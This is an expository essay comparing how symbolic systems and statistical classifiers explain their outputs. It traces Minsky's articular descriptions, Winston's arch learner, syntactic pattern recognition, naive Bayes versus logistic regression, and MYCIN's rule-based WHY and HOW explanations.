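# Descriptions and discriminations: can symbolic systems explain their outputs in ways statistical classifiers cannot?

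## What does it mean to describe something rather than tell it apart?

Some artificial intelligence programs sort their inputs into classes. A mail-sorting machine, for example, scans a handwritten mark and assigns it to the class of 7s. This decision is a *discrimination*, a choice among several classes with no account of the input's structure. Other programs produce a *description*, a structured account of the input's parts and how they relate, much as a person might report that a drawing shows a circle above a triangle, both inside a box.

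An old argument in the field says that this difference determines whether a system can explain its outputs. A system built from rules, logic or programs can, the argument goes, because people can read the expressions it works with, while a classifier built from learned numbers cannot. If that is right, a patient or loan applicant who asks why a machine made its decision would get a proper answer only from the first kind of system. Most artificial intelligence now uses neural networks, which consist of learned numbers, so the argument would mean that most current systems cannot explain their decisions.

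A *statistical classifier* starts from *features*, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the number of straight strokes in a handwritten mark. It combines them using numerical parameters, often called *weights*, and returns a class label. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs agree well enough with a set of labelled examples. A *symbolic system* computes by manipulating discrete expressions such as rules, logical formulas or programs. In the expression `ABOVE(circle, triangle)`, for example, ABOVE names a relation and the words in brackets name the things it relates. A program can take such an expression apart, look up the second item in the brackets, replace the triangle with a square, or compare the expression with another and list the differences.

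Marvin Minsky made the classic argument for going beyond sorting in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He was one of the main organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that defined the field, and his paper reviewed the field's first few years. In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, a short retrospective on the paper, Melanie Mitchell finds in it early forms of many current debates about intelligence.

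### The limits of a list of properties

Minsky defined a *property* as a test that gives 1 if a figure has the property and 0 if it lacks it. Applying several tests in a fixed order gives each figure a string of digits, which he called its Character. With the three properties "rectilinear", "connected" and "containing a loop", a square has the Character (1, 1, 1) and a circle has (0, 1, 1).

Three tests allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different strings, and n tests allow at most 2ⁿ. A designer can then group the strings with ANDs and ORs, for instance into "everything that is connected and has no loop". There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such groupings, or 256 for three tests. But no grouping can separate two figures that have the same string, however else they differ.

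To get from the string to a class label, the machine has to weigh the properties against one another. Minsky's scheme for this was probabilistic (statisticians now know it as naive Bayes). For each class j and each property i, the machine stores the probability pᵢⱼ that a member of the class has the property, and for each class it also stores φⱼ, the proportion of all figures that belong to it. Faced with a new figure, it computes a score for every class:

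score(j) = φⱼ × (product of pᵢⱼ over the properties present) × (product of 1 − pᵢⱼ over the properties absent)

The output is the class with the highest score. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each property present adds a fixed amount, log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)), to a constant for the class. Minsky noted that one can read this amount as the "weight of the evidence" for the class.

Suppose a machine uses this scheme to tell printed A's from O's, which are equally common. In this invented example, a sharp corner appears in 95% of A's and 5% of O's. A closed loop appears in 90% of A's, since some are badly printed, and in 98% of O's. If a mark has both a corner and a loop, the score for A is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.43, and the score for O is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.02, so the machine outputs "A". The calculation has no term for whether the corner sits on top of the loop.

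The multiplication is valid only if the properties are independent of one another within each class, which Minsky called a very strong condition. Storing a separate probability for every combination of properties removes this condition, but it takes 2ⁿ cells for n properties and soon becomes impractical. Minsky also thought that the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine, would probably never recognise a class like "figures having two separated parts", because it added up weighted evidence from randomly wired detectors, and no single detector or sum of detectors carries that information.

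The deeper problem is that the list of properties has a fixed size and covers the scene as a whole, which better weights would not fix. Minsky wrote that if a machine can recognise a chair and can recognise a table, it surely ought to be able to report that "there is a chair and a table". A designer could add properties for that combination, for "chair to the left of table", for two chairs, or for a chair under a table, but would have to add each one before the machine is shown a scene that needs it. When Minsky rewrote this part of the paper in December 2000 to simplify its notation, he wrote that "no formula of fixed form can represent arbitrary complex relationships".

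### The same recognisers, applied again to each part

Minsky proposed instead that the machine list the simple objects in a scene, however many there are, and state the relations among them. He called this an "articular" description because the machine must first articulate the scene, that is, divide it into parts.

His example is a drawing of nested figures inside a large box. On the left is a smaller box containing a circle above a triangle. On the right is a large circle containing two small circles side by side, with a third below them. A machine working in Minsky's way begins with the whole drawing and finds a box holding two subfigures, one to the left of the other. It then applies the same recognisers to the left-hand subfigure alone and finds a box holding two subfigures, one above the other. Both are simple shapes, so that branch is complete, and the machine repeats the process on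 the right-hand subfigure.

The 1961 paper wrote the relations as little pictorial signs. The revised version mostly uses words, which are easier to follow. IN(x, y) means that y is inside x, ABOVE(x, y) means that x is above y, and LEFT-OF(x, y), for which Minsky kept an arrow, means that x is to the left of y. The left-hand subfigure is then

`IN(box, ABOVE(circle, triangle))`

and the right-hand one is

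`IN(circle, ABOVE(LEFT-OF(circle, circle), circle))`

Setting these side by side inside the outer box gives the whole scene:

`IN(box, LEFT-OF(IN(box, ABOVE(circle, triangle)), IN(circle, ABOVE(LEFT-OF(circle, circle), circle))))`

The grammar has only one rule. An expression is the name of a relation followed by a list, and each member of the list is either a simple shape or another expression of the same form. Because an expression can contain other expressions, the description can grow with the scene. Recognisers for three shapes and three relations are enough to describe the eight parts of this drawing, and would be enough for a drawing with eighty. Minsky described the result as "arbitrarily complex descriptions from a fixed complexity classification-mechanism".

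A further step separates the arrangement from the things arranged. Replace every shape with a variable and the expression becomes a reusable pattern:

`SCENE(A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H) = IN(A, LEFT-OF(IN(B, ABOVE(C, D)), IN(E, ABOVE(LEFT-OF(F, G), H))))`

The original drawing is now SCENE(box, box, circle, triangle, circle, circle, circle, circle). Minsky showed two more drawings with other shapes in the same arrangement, and the pattern describes both with different substitutions. A program that has all three descriptions can determine that the scenes share a structure and list where they differ.

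With three shapes to choose from and eight places to fill, the pattern covers 3⁸ = 6,561 scenes. Thirteen yes-or-no properties could give each scene its own string, since 2¹³ = 8,192. A list of properties can therefore distinguish all the scenes in any finite set known in advance. If scenes can nest without limit, no fixed number of properties is enough. Even when the list can distinguish every scene, the string doesn't show which digits describe the same part of the picture.

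Minsky did not treat the two approaches as entirely separate. He regarded the Character as already a "very rudimentary" description, in the form of a list. Articular description, in turn, depends on discrimination at its lowest level, where something has to decide that a given outline is a circle. The programmer chooses that level: for some purposes a triangle is a simple object, and for others it is three lines and three corners. Nor had Minsky shown that a machine could divide a figure into parts. He wrote that such a machine would need a new element, the ability to "attend fully" to a selected part, and reported that he and L. Hodes were still working on programs of this kind. The argument concerns what each form of output can express. Obtaining a good description from a messy photograph is a separate problem, which proved harder for decades.

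### Learning a description from four scenes

In 1961, Minsky wanted machines that could solve problems and was hardly concerned with explanation. He thought a description would be more useful to the rest of a program than a label or a number. He and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert illustrated this with chess in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971). In their example, a program looks ahead and discovers that an enemy knight could jump to a certain square and attack the queen and a rook at once. The usual program of the time would reduce this to a lower score for the position. If it returned a description of the threat instead, the part of the program that proposes moves could search for one that guards the square or moves a threatened piece away.

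They had the same complaint about learning by adjusting weights. Training leaves only an array of numbers, and the weight of any one factor depends so much on the other factors that "each number itself has no separate meaning". Minsky returned to this opacity in 1990. In 1971 he and Papert also conjectured that no procedure of small successive adjustments could train networks with many layers, though they admitted they could not prove it. They were wrong about that, since engineers now train practically every large neural network this way. Their remark about separate meanings does not depend on the conjecture and has held up better.

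Minsky and Papert's favourite example of the alternative was a program by Patrick Winston, described in *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), an MIT doctoral thesis that Minsky supervised. For each scene of children's building blocks, the program built a network whose nodes stood for blocks and whose labelled links stood for relations such as "supports" and "touches". It could also compare two networks and produce a third that described the difference between them. Minsky and Papert traced how it learned the concept of an arch over four scenes.

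The teacher begins with two upright blocks and a brick lying across them, and labels the scene an arch. The program stores the network under that name. In the next scene the uprights touch, and the teacher labels it a non-arch. The program compares it with the stored network, finds one important difference, the contact between the uprights, and marks contact as forbidden. The third scene, also a non-arch, lacks the support relations, so the program marks support as compulsory. Finally the teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program loosens its description by finding the smallest category it already has that includes both bricks and wedges, which is "prism". (A pyramid would have required the broader category "object".) The finished description amounts to a prism resting on two upright blocks that must not touch.

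Winston's program learns much of what it knows about arches from scenes that almost qualify, which he called *near misses*. Because a near miss differs from an arch in one important respect, the program can trace the failure to a single relation and change its description at once, whereas a learner that adjusts weights would shift many numbers slightly and need more examples. Winston (2010) was still teaching the arch forty years later, in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course, as a case of one-shot learning.

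Four examples is impressively few, but Winston had already supplied the relations, the categories of block and the rules for deciding which differences count as important. The program learned a new arrangement of those relations. Ranking support and contact above colour makes sense in the block world but could be useless in another domain. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that the outcome also depended on the order of the examples, and that a bad order could put the program irreparably off track.

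Before the program has the concept of an arch, it describes a scene of nine blocks with an almost useless tangle of links. Once it has the concept, it can group the blocks into arches and relate the arches to one another, which makes the description far shorter.

### Description as the goal of recognition

During the 1970s, a branch of engineering called *syntactic pattern recognition* grew up around the same idea. Its leading figure was K. S. Fu of Purdue University. The approach borrows from linguistics, where a grammar describes how a sentence breaks down into phrases and then words. Here, a grammar describes how a pattern breaks down into subpatterns and finally into *primitives*, the smallest pieces that the system recognises directly. The system recognises a pattern by *parsing* it, which means working out how the rules of the grammar could have produced it.

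A line drawing of a house makes a compact example. The primitives are four strokes, each with a direction: *a* runs horizontally to the right, *b* slopes up, *c* slopes down and *d* goes straight up. The sign + joins the end of one piece to the start of the next, ~ reverses a stroke, and * lays two pieces so that they share both their starting point and their end point. The grammar has three rules:

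`roof = (b + c) * a`

`wall = ((~d) + a) + d`

`house = roof * wall`

The roof is a triangle made of a rising stroke, a falling stroke and a horizontal one. The wall goes down, across and up, and the last rule attaches it to the two lower corners of the roof. If a drawing parses, the system produces the label "house" and a record of which strokes form the roof and which form the wall. If one of the sloping strokes is missing, the parse fails at the roof rule.

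Engineers had a practical reason to want descriptions. Handwritten digits fall into ten classes, so a label is enough. Fingerprints, chromosomes and continuous speech take too many forms for each form to be its own class, so recognising one has to mean describing it. Fu's 1974 textbook, *Syntactic Methods in Pattern Recognition*, gathered the methods and included appendices on chromosome patterns and Chinese characters. In a review, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1977) admired its coverage of the literature but said it lacked a sharp judgement of each approach's strengths and weaknesses.

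Real images are noisy, and a strict grammar rejects a house with one crooked line, so part of Fu's book deals with probabilistic grammars. Tsai and Fu (1980) combined grammars and statistics more closely. In their system, the grammar divides a pattern into parts, rules attached to the grammar compute numerical attributes of those parts, and the system then classifies the pattern statistically from those attributes. They argued that measurement often works poorly without structural analysis to guide it, because a system has to find the parts before it can usefully measure them. By 1980, then, a single system could both describe its input and classify it statistically.

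### Trace, justification and change

Someone who asks for an explanation of a machine's output may want a *trace*, a record of the steps the system took to reach it. They may want a *justification*, the reasons for thinking that those steps, or the rules behind them, were correct. Or they may want to know what change in the input would have changed the output. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

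When Winston's program rejects a structure as an arch because its uprights touch, the trace is easy to produce and read. The program found a brick resting on two blocks, matched the scene against its stored network for "arch", and found a contact link between the uprights, which the network marks as forbidden. It is just as plain that moving the uprights apart would have changed the outcome.

The program cannot justify its rule that an arch's uprights must not touch. Its only basis for the rule is that a teacher once labelled a scene with touching uprights a non-arch. Minsky and Papert imagined a child who discovers the same rule by playing with a toy car, which cannot get through when the posts are together. That gives the child a reason for the rule. They conceded that the program's learned description does not explicitly contain the idea of a passage or a hole, so the reason is missing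 from the network even though every line of it is readable.

The machine that sorts A's from O's has a complete and very short trace, consisting of a few multiplications and a comparison. Arithmetic also shows the effect of a change in the input. If the corner is removed, the score for A drops to 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.90, about 0.02, while the score for O rises to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.98, about 0.47, and the output becomes "O". The frequency of corners among the A's in the data even provides a justification of a kind. We can therefore answer at least some of these questions for a classifier, but the answers are in terms of its features, and their usefulness depends on what those features are. "It has a corner" is useful to a person. If the features were the brightness values of ten thousand separate dots, the answers would be just as exact, but hardly anyone could use them.

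An explanation can also be easy to understand but false. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. A visitor who is told that Winston's program rejected the structure because a toy car could not get through will probably be satisfied, but nothing in the program represents cars or gaps. A faithful explanation is that the uprights touch and the stored description forbids that. This explanation would be just as faithful if the teacher had mislabelled the second scene and the rule were wrong.

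## Do symbolic systems always describe and statistical ones only discriminate?

Winston's program worked with symbols and produced descriptions, while the machine that sorted A's from O's worked with numbers and produced labels. Examples like these make it easy to treat two distinctions as one. Whether a system computes with discrete expressions or with fitted numbers is a fact about its workings. Whether it returns a description or a class label is a fact about its output. All four combinations exist:

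| | Returns a class label | Returns a description |
|---|---|---|
| **Computes with discrete expressions** | A learned rule that labels any foul-smelling mushroom poisonous | Winston's program, which lists the blocks in a scene and which of them support which |
| **Computes with fitted numbers** | The machine that sorts A's from O's by weighing evidence | A neural network that writes captions for photographs |

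The mushroom rule and the captioning network do not fit the old argument well. Anyone can read the rule, but it barely describes the mushroom. The network uses learned numbers to produce sentences about objects and their relations.

### Just enough to pick out an elephant

In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of programs that learn rules from examples, distinguished two kinds of description that such a program might learn for a class. A *characteristic* description lists everything the members of the class have in common, while a *discriminant* description contains just enough to separate the class from others. Both describe a whole class, whereas Minsky's descriptions were of a single drawing.

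Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, illustrate the difference with elephants. Their discriminant rule is

`elephant :- trunk.`

The sign `:-` means "if", so an animal is an elephant if it has a trunk. This is a quick and effective test, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn nothing from it about the animal's size, skin or ears. The characteristic rule runs in the other direction:

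`heavy, large, gray, bigEars, tusks, trunk :- elephant.`

If an animal is an elephant, it has all of these properties. A characteristic rule like this goes from the class to its properties, so it does not classify anything by itself, because "elephants are grey" does not imply that a grey animal is an elephant.

Some sets of conditions both describe a group and discriminate it from others. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, gives the example of a table of 13 people, four of whom went to university. All four have high incomes, so the conditions "university education" and "university education and high income" pick out the same four people. The longer version describes the group more fully, but both versions score the same in a learning program that measures only correct decisions.

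Most such programs tend to produce the shorter version. A typical rule learner starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing whichever gives the best score. One common score is (p + 1) / (p + n + 2), where p is the number of examples of the target class that the rule covers and n is the number of other examples it covers. In a widely used dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, the condition "odour is foul" covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, for a score of 2,161/2,162. No further condition could raise that score, so the learner stops adding conditions, sets those mushrooms aside and looks for its next rule, which is "gills are buff". It ends up with eleven rules that together cover every poisonous mushroom in the data, and nine of them have a single condition.

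Fürnkranz and colleagues compare this list with the output of a different learner, which gives more weight to keeping poisonous mushrooms covered than to excluding edible ones quickly. It produces only seven rules, but they are much longer. The first covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms that have a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules more convincing, and the online workers they asked to compare pairs of rules showed no general preference for shorter ones. The longer rule describes more features of the mushrooms, but not all of these help to identify the poisonous ones, since almost every mushroom in the dataset has a white veil, including the edible ones.

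Both lists are symbolic, and both sort these mushrooms without error. "Poisonous, because it smells foul" is a true and complete trace of the decision, but it doesn't describe the rest of the mushroom or explain why the smell is associated with poison. Sometimes one distinguishing feature is enough. If someone asks why an animal is an elephant and not a rhinoceros, "it has a trunk" is a better answer than "it is heavy, large and grey", which fits both animals.

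Michalski wanted learning programs to do more than discriminate between classes. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, quote his *comprehensibility postulate*, under which a computer that learns from examples should produce "symbolic descriptions of given entities, semantically and structurally similar" to those a human expert would produce after observing the same things. Each component of a description should be a single chunk of information that a person can put directly into natural language, and the description should combine quantitative and qualitative concepts.

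Alonso and colleagues conclude that purely numerical methods such as neural networks do not satisfy the postulate unless someone converts their results into a readable form afterwards. Much symbolic learning does not satisfy it either. Each condition in the eleven-rule mushroom list is easy to put into words, but an expert would be unlikely to describe poisonous mushrooms as the ones that smell foul, or else have buff gills, or else smell pungent, and so on for eight more rules.

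A longer rule is not always a better description either. In *Learning and Generalization of Characteristic Descriptions*, Dietterich and Michalski (1979) wrote that programs for learning structural descriptions describe data through logical, functional and causal relationships that traditional data analysis cannot discover. The causal claim was ambitious, since a property that goes with a class in the data may have no real connection with it. In one of Fürnkranz's examples, 80% of customers who buy nappies also buy beer, but so do 80% of all customers. Dropping the nappies from the rule leaves the percentage unchanged and removes the false suggestion that the two purchases are connected.

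### Different classes, identical decisions

The characteristic elephant rule also has a factual problem, because many female Asian elephants have no visible tusks. Few natural classes have a long list of properties that every member shares. An obvious repair is to replace "elephants have tusks" with the percentage that do, but this makes the rule statistical.

A *generative* model of classification estimates p(x|y), the probability of all of an input's features, x, given that it belongs to class y. It also estimates how common each class is, and combines the two using Bayes' rule to get p(y|x), the probability of the class given the input. A *discriminative* model fits p(y|x) directly or maps inputs straight to labels.

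Minsky's scheme for weighing evidence, naive Bayes, is generative. It returns only a label, but its stored table of how often each property occurs in each class is a rough description of the classes. The corresponding discriminative model is *logistic regression*. For two classes, it adds up a weight for each property that is present, plus a constant called the intercept, and picks one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Ng and Jordan treat the two models as a pair in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* because both can produce the same family of decision formulas but are fitted to optimise different quantities.

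An invented example shows what the discriminative model leaves out. Two woods contain two species of mushroom, P and Q, and some mushrooms of each species have spots:

| | P, spotted | P, plain | Q, spotted | Q, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First wood** | 200 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| **Second wood** | 100 | 100 | 40 | 160 |

In the first wood, 80% of P's and 50% of Q's have spots. In the second, the figures are 50% and 20%. For naive Bayes, the weight of the spots is the evidence for P when they are present minus the evidence for P when they are absent:

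First wood: ln(0.8/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.5) = ln 1.6 − ln 0.4 = ln 4

Second wood: ln(0.5/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.8) = ln 2.5 − ln 0.625 = ln 4

The weights are the same in both woods, and so is the intercept, which combines the evidence from absent spots with the relative numbers of the two species. The intercept is ln 0.4 + ln(250/160) in the first wood and ln 0.625 + ln(200/200) in the second. Both equal ln 0.625, because the higher proportion of P's in the first wood exactly offsets its lower first term.

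Logistic regression therefore gives the same two numbers when fitted to either wood. It labels every spotted mushroom P, with a probability of about 71%, and every plain one Q, with about 62%. These probabilities are correct in both woods, but they aren't enough to work out whether P's usually have spots. Naive Bayes stores a third number, which together with the other two is enough to recover the proportions in the table.

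Someone who hears the explanation "it is a P, because it has spots" may well picture P as a spotted species, even though half of the P's in the second wood are plain. The weight would still be very close to ln 4 if only 2% of P's and 0.5% of Q's had spots.

Naive Bayes has the same limits as Minsky's list of properties. It can record that 80% of P's have spots, but not how the spots are arranged.

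### Why throw the description away?

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, preferred discriminative models because he thought one should solve a classification problem directly and never solve a more general problem on the way. For example, deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat is easier than modelling everything about it.

Ng and Jordan found that, with unlimited data, logistic regression has an error rate at least as low as that of naive Bayes. If two features measure nearly the same thing, naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, whereas logistic regression can adjust its weights to compensate. But naive Bayes can approach its own best error rate with far fewer examples. Under certain conditions, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the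 number of features. Experiments on 15 datasets supported this pattern, with naive Bayes ahead when examples were scarce and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it as they accumulated.

Another weakness of discriminative training is that a classifier can succeed using very little of its input. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well using only the background. This *shortcut* fails when a waterbird appears on land. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether a model that has to account for the whole image would avoid such shortcuts.

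The generative classifiers for images were diffusion models, neural networks that learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify a photograph of a bird as a waterbird or a landbird, the method adds noise and has the network predict that noise twice, once assuming a waterbird and once assuming a landbird. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the class with the smaller error. On the combination of bird and background that each system handled worst, the generative classifier was right 79.4% of the time and a standard discriminative network 32.2%. On ordinary test pictures, the generative classifier was right 96.8% of the time and the discriminative network 88.8%.

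The generative method did better on all five benchmarks that Li and colleagues used to test performance under changed conditions, though not always by so much. On a set of online comments, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.3% to 61.4%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 79.8%, against 90.6% for standard training. The image classifiers also differed in architecture, so this comparison is looser than the one between naive Bayes and logistic regression. Li and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the improvement and attributed it to the training objective, which forces the network to learn all the features of the input.

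A diffusion model can generate a picture of a typical waterbird, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. In that sense it has learned far more about the class. But it stores what it has learned in many weights, not in a list of parts or relations that a person could read. Modelling the full class made the classifier's decisions more reliable but no easier to explain.

### A program with probabilities in it

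In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum describe a probabilistic system they built that does produce readable structure. It works with handwritten characters from many of the world's alphabets and represents each one as a small program for drawing it.

The program specifies how many strokes the character has and builds each stroke from a library of simple pen movements. It also specifies whether each stroke begins independently or at the start, at the end, or somewhere along an earlier stroke. The system estimates the probability of each choice from drawings in 30 alphabets. Each run of the program draws the character slightly differently, as a person would.

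Given a single picture of an unfamiliar character, the system searches for the programs most likely to have produced it. To decide whether a second picture shows the same character, it computes how well those programs, allowing for some variation, account for the second picture. In the main test, the system was given one example of a new character and had to find another among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network in the comparison. When judges had to tell new examples drawn by the system from ones drawn by people, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

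This system does not fit neatly into either row of the table at the start of the section. Its programs are discrete expressions that a person can read, but it finds and compares them by calculating probabilities. It also uses its descriptions to make decisions. For example, it might match two characters because both consist of a long vertical stroke with a short one branching off halfway down. As with Winston's blocks, however, the designers supplied much of the vocabulary. They decided that characters consist of strokes and which relations between strokes were possible.

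### Networks that write descriptions

Neural captioning systems need much less of this help. In *Show and Tell* (2015), Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at Google connected two networks. The first converts a photograph into a list of numbers, and the second converts that list into a sentence, one word at a time. At each step, the second network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the photograph and the words so far.

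A captioning system of this kind is discriminative, since it models the probability of a sentence given an image and does not model the image. It chooses each word from a fixed set of classes, and repeats the choice to produce a description of whatever length is needed. This resembles Minsky's repeated use of the same recognisers, though the network does not explicitly divide the picture into parts.

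A *scene graph* is closer still to what Minsky had in mind. It is a network like Winston's, but for the objects in a photograph, with links such as `man – riding – horse`. Systems that produce scene graphs can score well while making little use of the relations in the picture, so a description can rest on the same sort of shortcut as a class label. In *Neural Motifs* (2018), Rowan Zellers and colleagues tried a simple method that took the labels of two detected objects and returned the relation that most often linked such objects in the training data. For a man and a horse, that might be "riding", whether or not the man was on the horse. This method beat the best previous systems by a relative 3.6% on average.

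More recent systems write the whole graph as text. In *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, Zuyao Chen and colleagues (2025) first used example scene graphs to train a language model that accepts images. They then rewarded it for recovering the objects and relations that human annotators had marked, and for following the required format. The rewards greatly reduced failed outputs, and the model outperformed earlier specialised systems on two standard benchmarks. One measure averages over types of relation, so a system cannot do well on it just by getting common relations like "on" right.

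Statistical systems can therefore produce the kind of output that Minsky wanted. But a scene graph describes the picture without explaining the network's decisions. A user who asks why the network wrote "riding" instead of "standing beside" cannot find the reason in the graph. The network may be able to generate a sentence explaining its choice, but that sentence could be false.

The mushroom rule does answer such a question. It describes almost nothing, yet "because it smells foul" is the actual basis of the decision, which suggests that readable symbols in the computation matter more than a rich description in the output. But Winston's program gives a much more informative answer when it rejects an arch because the uprights touch, which it can do only because it has described the blocks and their relations. These two examples don't settle whether the power to explain comes from the symbols,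 from the description, or only from the two together.

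## How does a rule-based system explain its own conclusion?

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, is the strongest historical case for explanation by a symbolic system. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built it to advise doctors on blood infections and, later, meningitis. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to individual cases. The doctor answered its questions at a terminal, and it listed the organisms most likely responsible and recommended drugs. Hospitals never used it routinely, but it performed well and many later systems copied its design.

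MYCIN's diagnoses were mostly labels. It didn't describe an infection the way Winston's program described an arch, so its explanations had to come from the rules it used to reach a diagnosis.

### From a goal down to a question

Rule 9, one of the simplest, looks like this when slightly shortened:

`IF the organism is gram-negative AND it is a coccus THEN its identity is Neisseria (0.8)`

The gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative, and a coccus is a round bacterium. The number is a *certainty factor*, the experts' estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. It ranges from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

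MYCIN used these rules by *backward chaining*, which means starting from a question and looking for rules that could answer it. To identify an organism, the program went through its list of rules that concluded something about identity. When it had not yet determined whether a rule's condition held, doing so became a new goal with its own list of rules. If no rule could help, the program prompted the doctor for the answer, then returned to the rule that needed it.

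Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which this search had gone several levels deep by the fifteenth question. In outline:

```
Goal: identity of the organism
   Rule 9 fails, because the organism is a rod and not a coccus
   Rule 3 needs the organism's category
      Goal: category of the organism
         Rule 37 needs to know where the patient caught the infection
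            Goal: did the patient catch it in hospital?
               No rules for this, so ask the doctor (question 15)
```

During a consultation, MYCIN stored a structure that its builders called the history tree. For every goal, the tree recorded whether the program had asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed.

### WHY goes up the tree and HOW goes down

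Suppose the doctor responds to question 15 by typing WHY. The program moves one step up the tree to the rule that uses the answer, and prints that rule with its established conditions separated from those still open. In this case, it prints rule 37 and shows that the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

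A second WHY moves the explanation up another level. The program needs the organism's category because rule 3 identifies the organism by comparing it with the members of that category.

The HOW command works in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rules or answers behind it. The program numbers each statement it prints, so the doctor can pick one and ask how the program established, for example, that the organism is facultative. The program then shows that rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). If the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, the program shows that the doctor supplied this fact in answer to question 11.

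After the consultation, the doctor can also ask why something did not happen. To explain why it ruled out streptococcus, the program searches for rules that could have concluded streptococcus and finds only one, rule 33. It then finds the condition that blocked the rule, which required the organism to be a coccus. If the doctor asks why it couldn't be a coccus, the program replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

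### Adding up the evidence

A rule's certainty factor applies in full only when its conditions are certain. Otherwise, MYCIN multiplies the factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. The organism above is facultative with a certainty of only 0.8, so even if rule 37's other conditions are certain, the rule supports its conclusion with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. Suppose one supports it at 0.7 and another at 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.3 below full certainty, and the second closes four-tenths of that gap:

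0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82

Taking the rules in the opposite order gives 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, which is also 0.82. The total never goes above 1, no matter how many rules agree.

The doctor can follow this process too. In one consultation reproduced by Scott and colleagues, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. The program listed three rules that raised this figure to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. A reader can work backwards through the formula to calculate that the rules contributed about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42.

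The list doesn't explain why this is a sensible way to combine evidence. Elsaesser, in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, complained that the explanations in most expert systems likewise did not cover how certainty changes when a rule fires. The formula treats each rule as a separate piece of evidence, so if two rules depend on the same fact, that fact counts twice, as it can in naive Bayes.

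MYCIN's certainty factors are also hard to interpret. William Clancey, who worked on the system's explanations, later noted that the factors generally mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment. A factor of 0.4 might therefore mean that an organism was fairly likely, or that it was unlikely but would be dangerous to leave untreated.

### The explanation is the computation

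MYCIN's explanations are faithful because the program generates them from the rules it uses. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. The builders composed all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks to fill in, so new rules need no separate explanatory text. If someone changes the 0.8 in rule 9 to 0.6, the printed explanation changes too.

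*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) contrasts this method with *canned text*, explanations that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. If someone later changes the program but forgets to update the text, the text will describe something the program no longer does.

The guarantee is weaker for the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that chooses which rule to try next. The explanation routines could read the rules but not the interpreter's code, so programmers built their own knowledge of the interpreter into those routines. Any mistake they made could have led to a false explanation.

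A faithful trace can also be hard to use. Before XPLAIN, Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis and explained itself by translating its code into English. When it described how it had checked one patient's thyroid, it reported adding a condition to one internal list, removing it from another, and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. All of this was true, but the program never plainly stated what the doctor needed to know, which was that it was going to cut the dose by a third.

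Programmers still build systems that explain themselves in this way. *FÆRDXEL* (2024) presents a rule-based system for Danish traffic law that lets users click through the steps behind a conclusion. The explanation stops at the facts of the case, such as that the defendant was driving a certain car, because a person entered them. Users can also add or remove facts and see how the conclusion changes, which helps them find out what would have made a difference.

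### Why young children don't get tetracycline

In the late 1970s, Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. He built a program called GUIDON to take medical students through cases, on the theory that students would understand rules that came from human experts. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published as a journal article in 1983, describes how little the explanations could help a student.

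His clearest example is a rule about an antibiotic:

`IF the patient is under 8 years old THEN do not prescribe tetracycline`

MYCIN can print this rule but cannot explain why it is a good one. Clancey set out the missing reasons as a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug builds up in growing bones → the teeth become discoloured → this is an undesirable change to the body → do not give the drug

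The program didn't need the middle steps to give the right advice, because they are the same for every child. The steps matter when a case is unusual. If an infection could kill the child and tetracycline is the drug that would stop it, a doctor who knows that the rule is there to protect teeth will break the rule. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell that this case is an exception.

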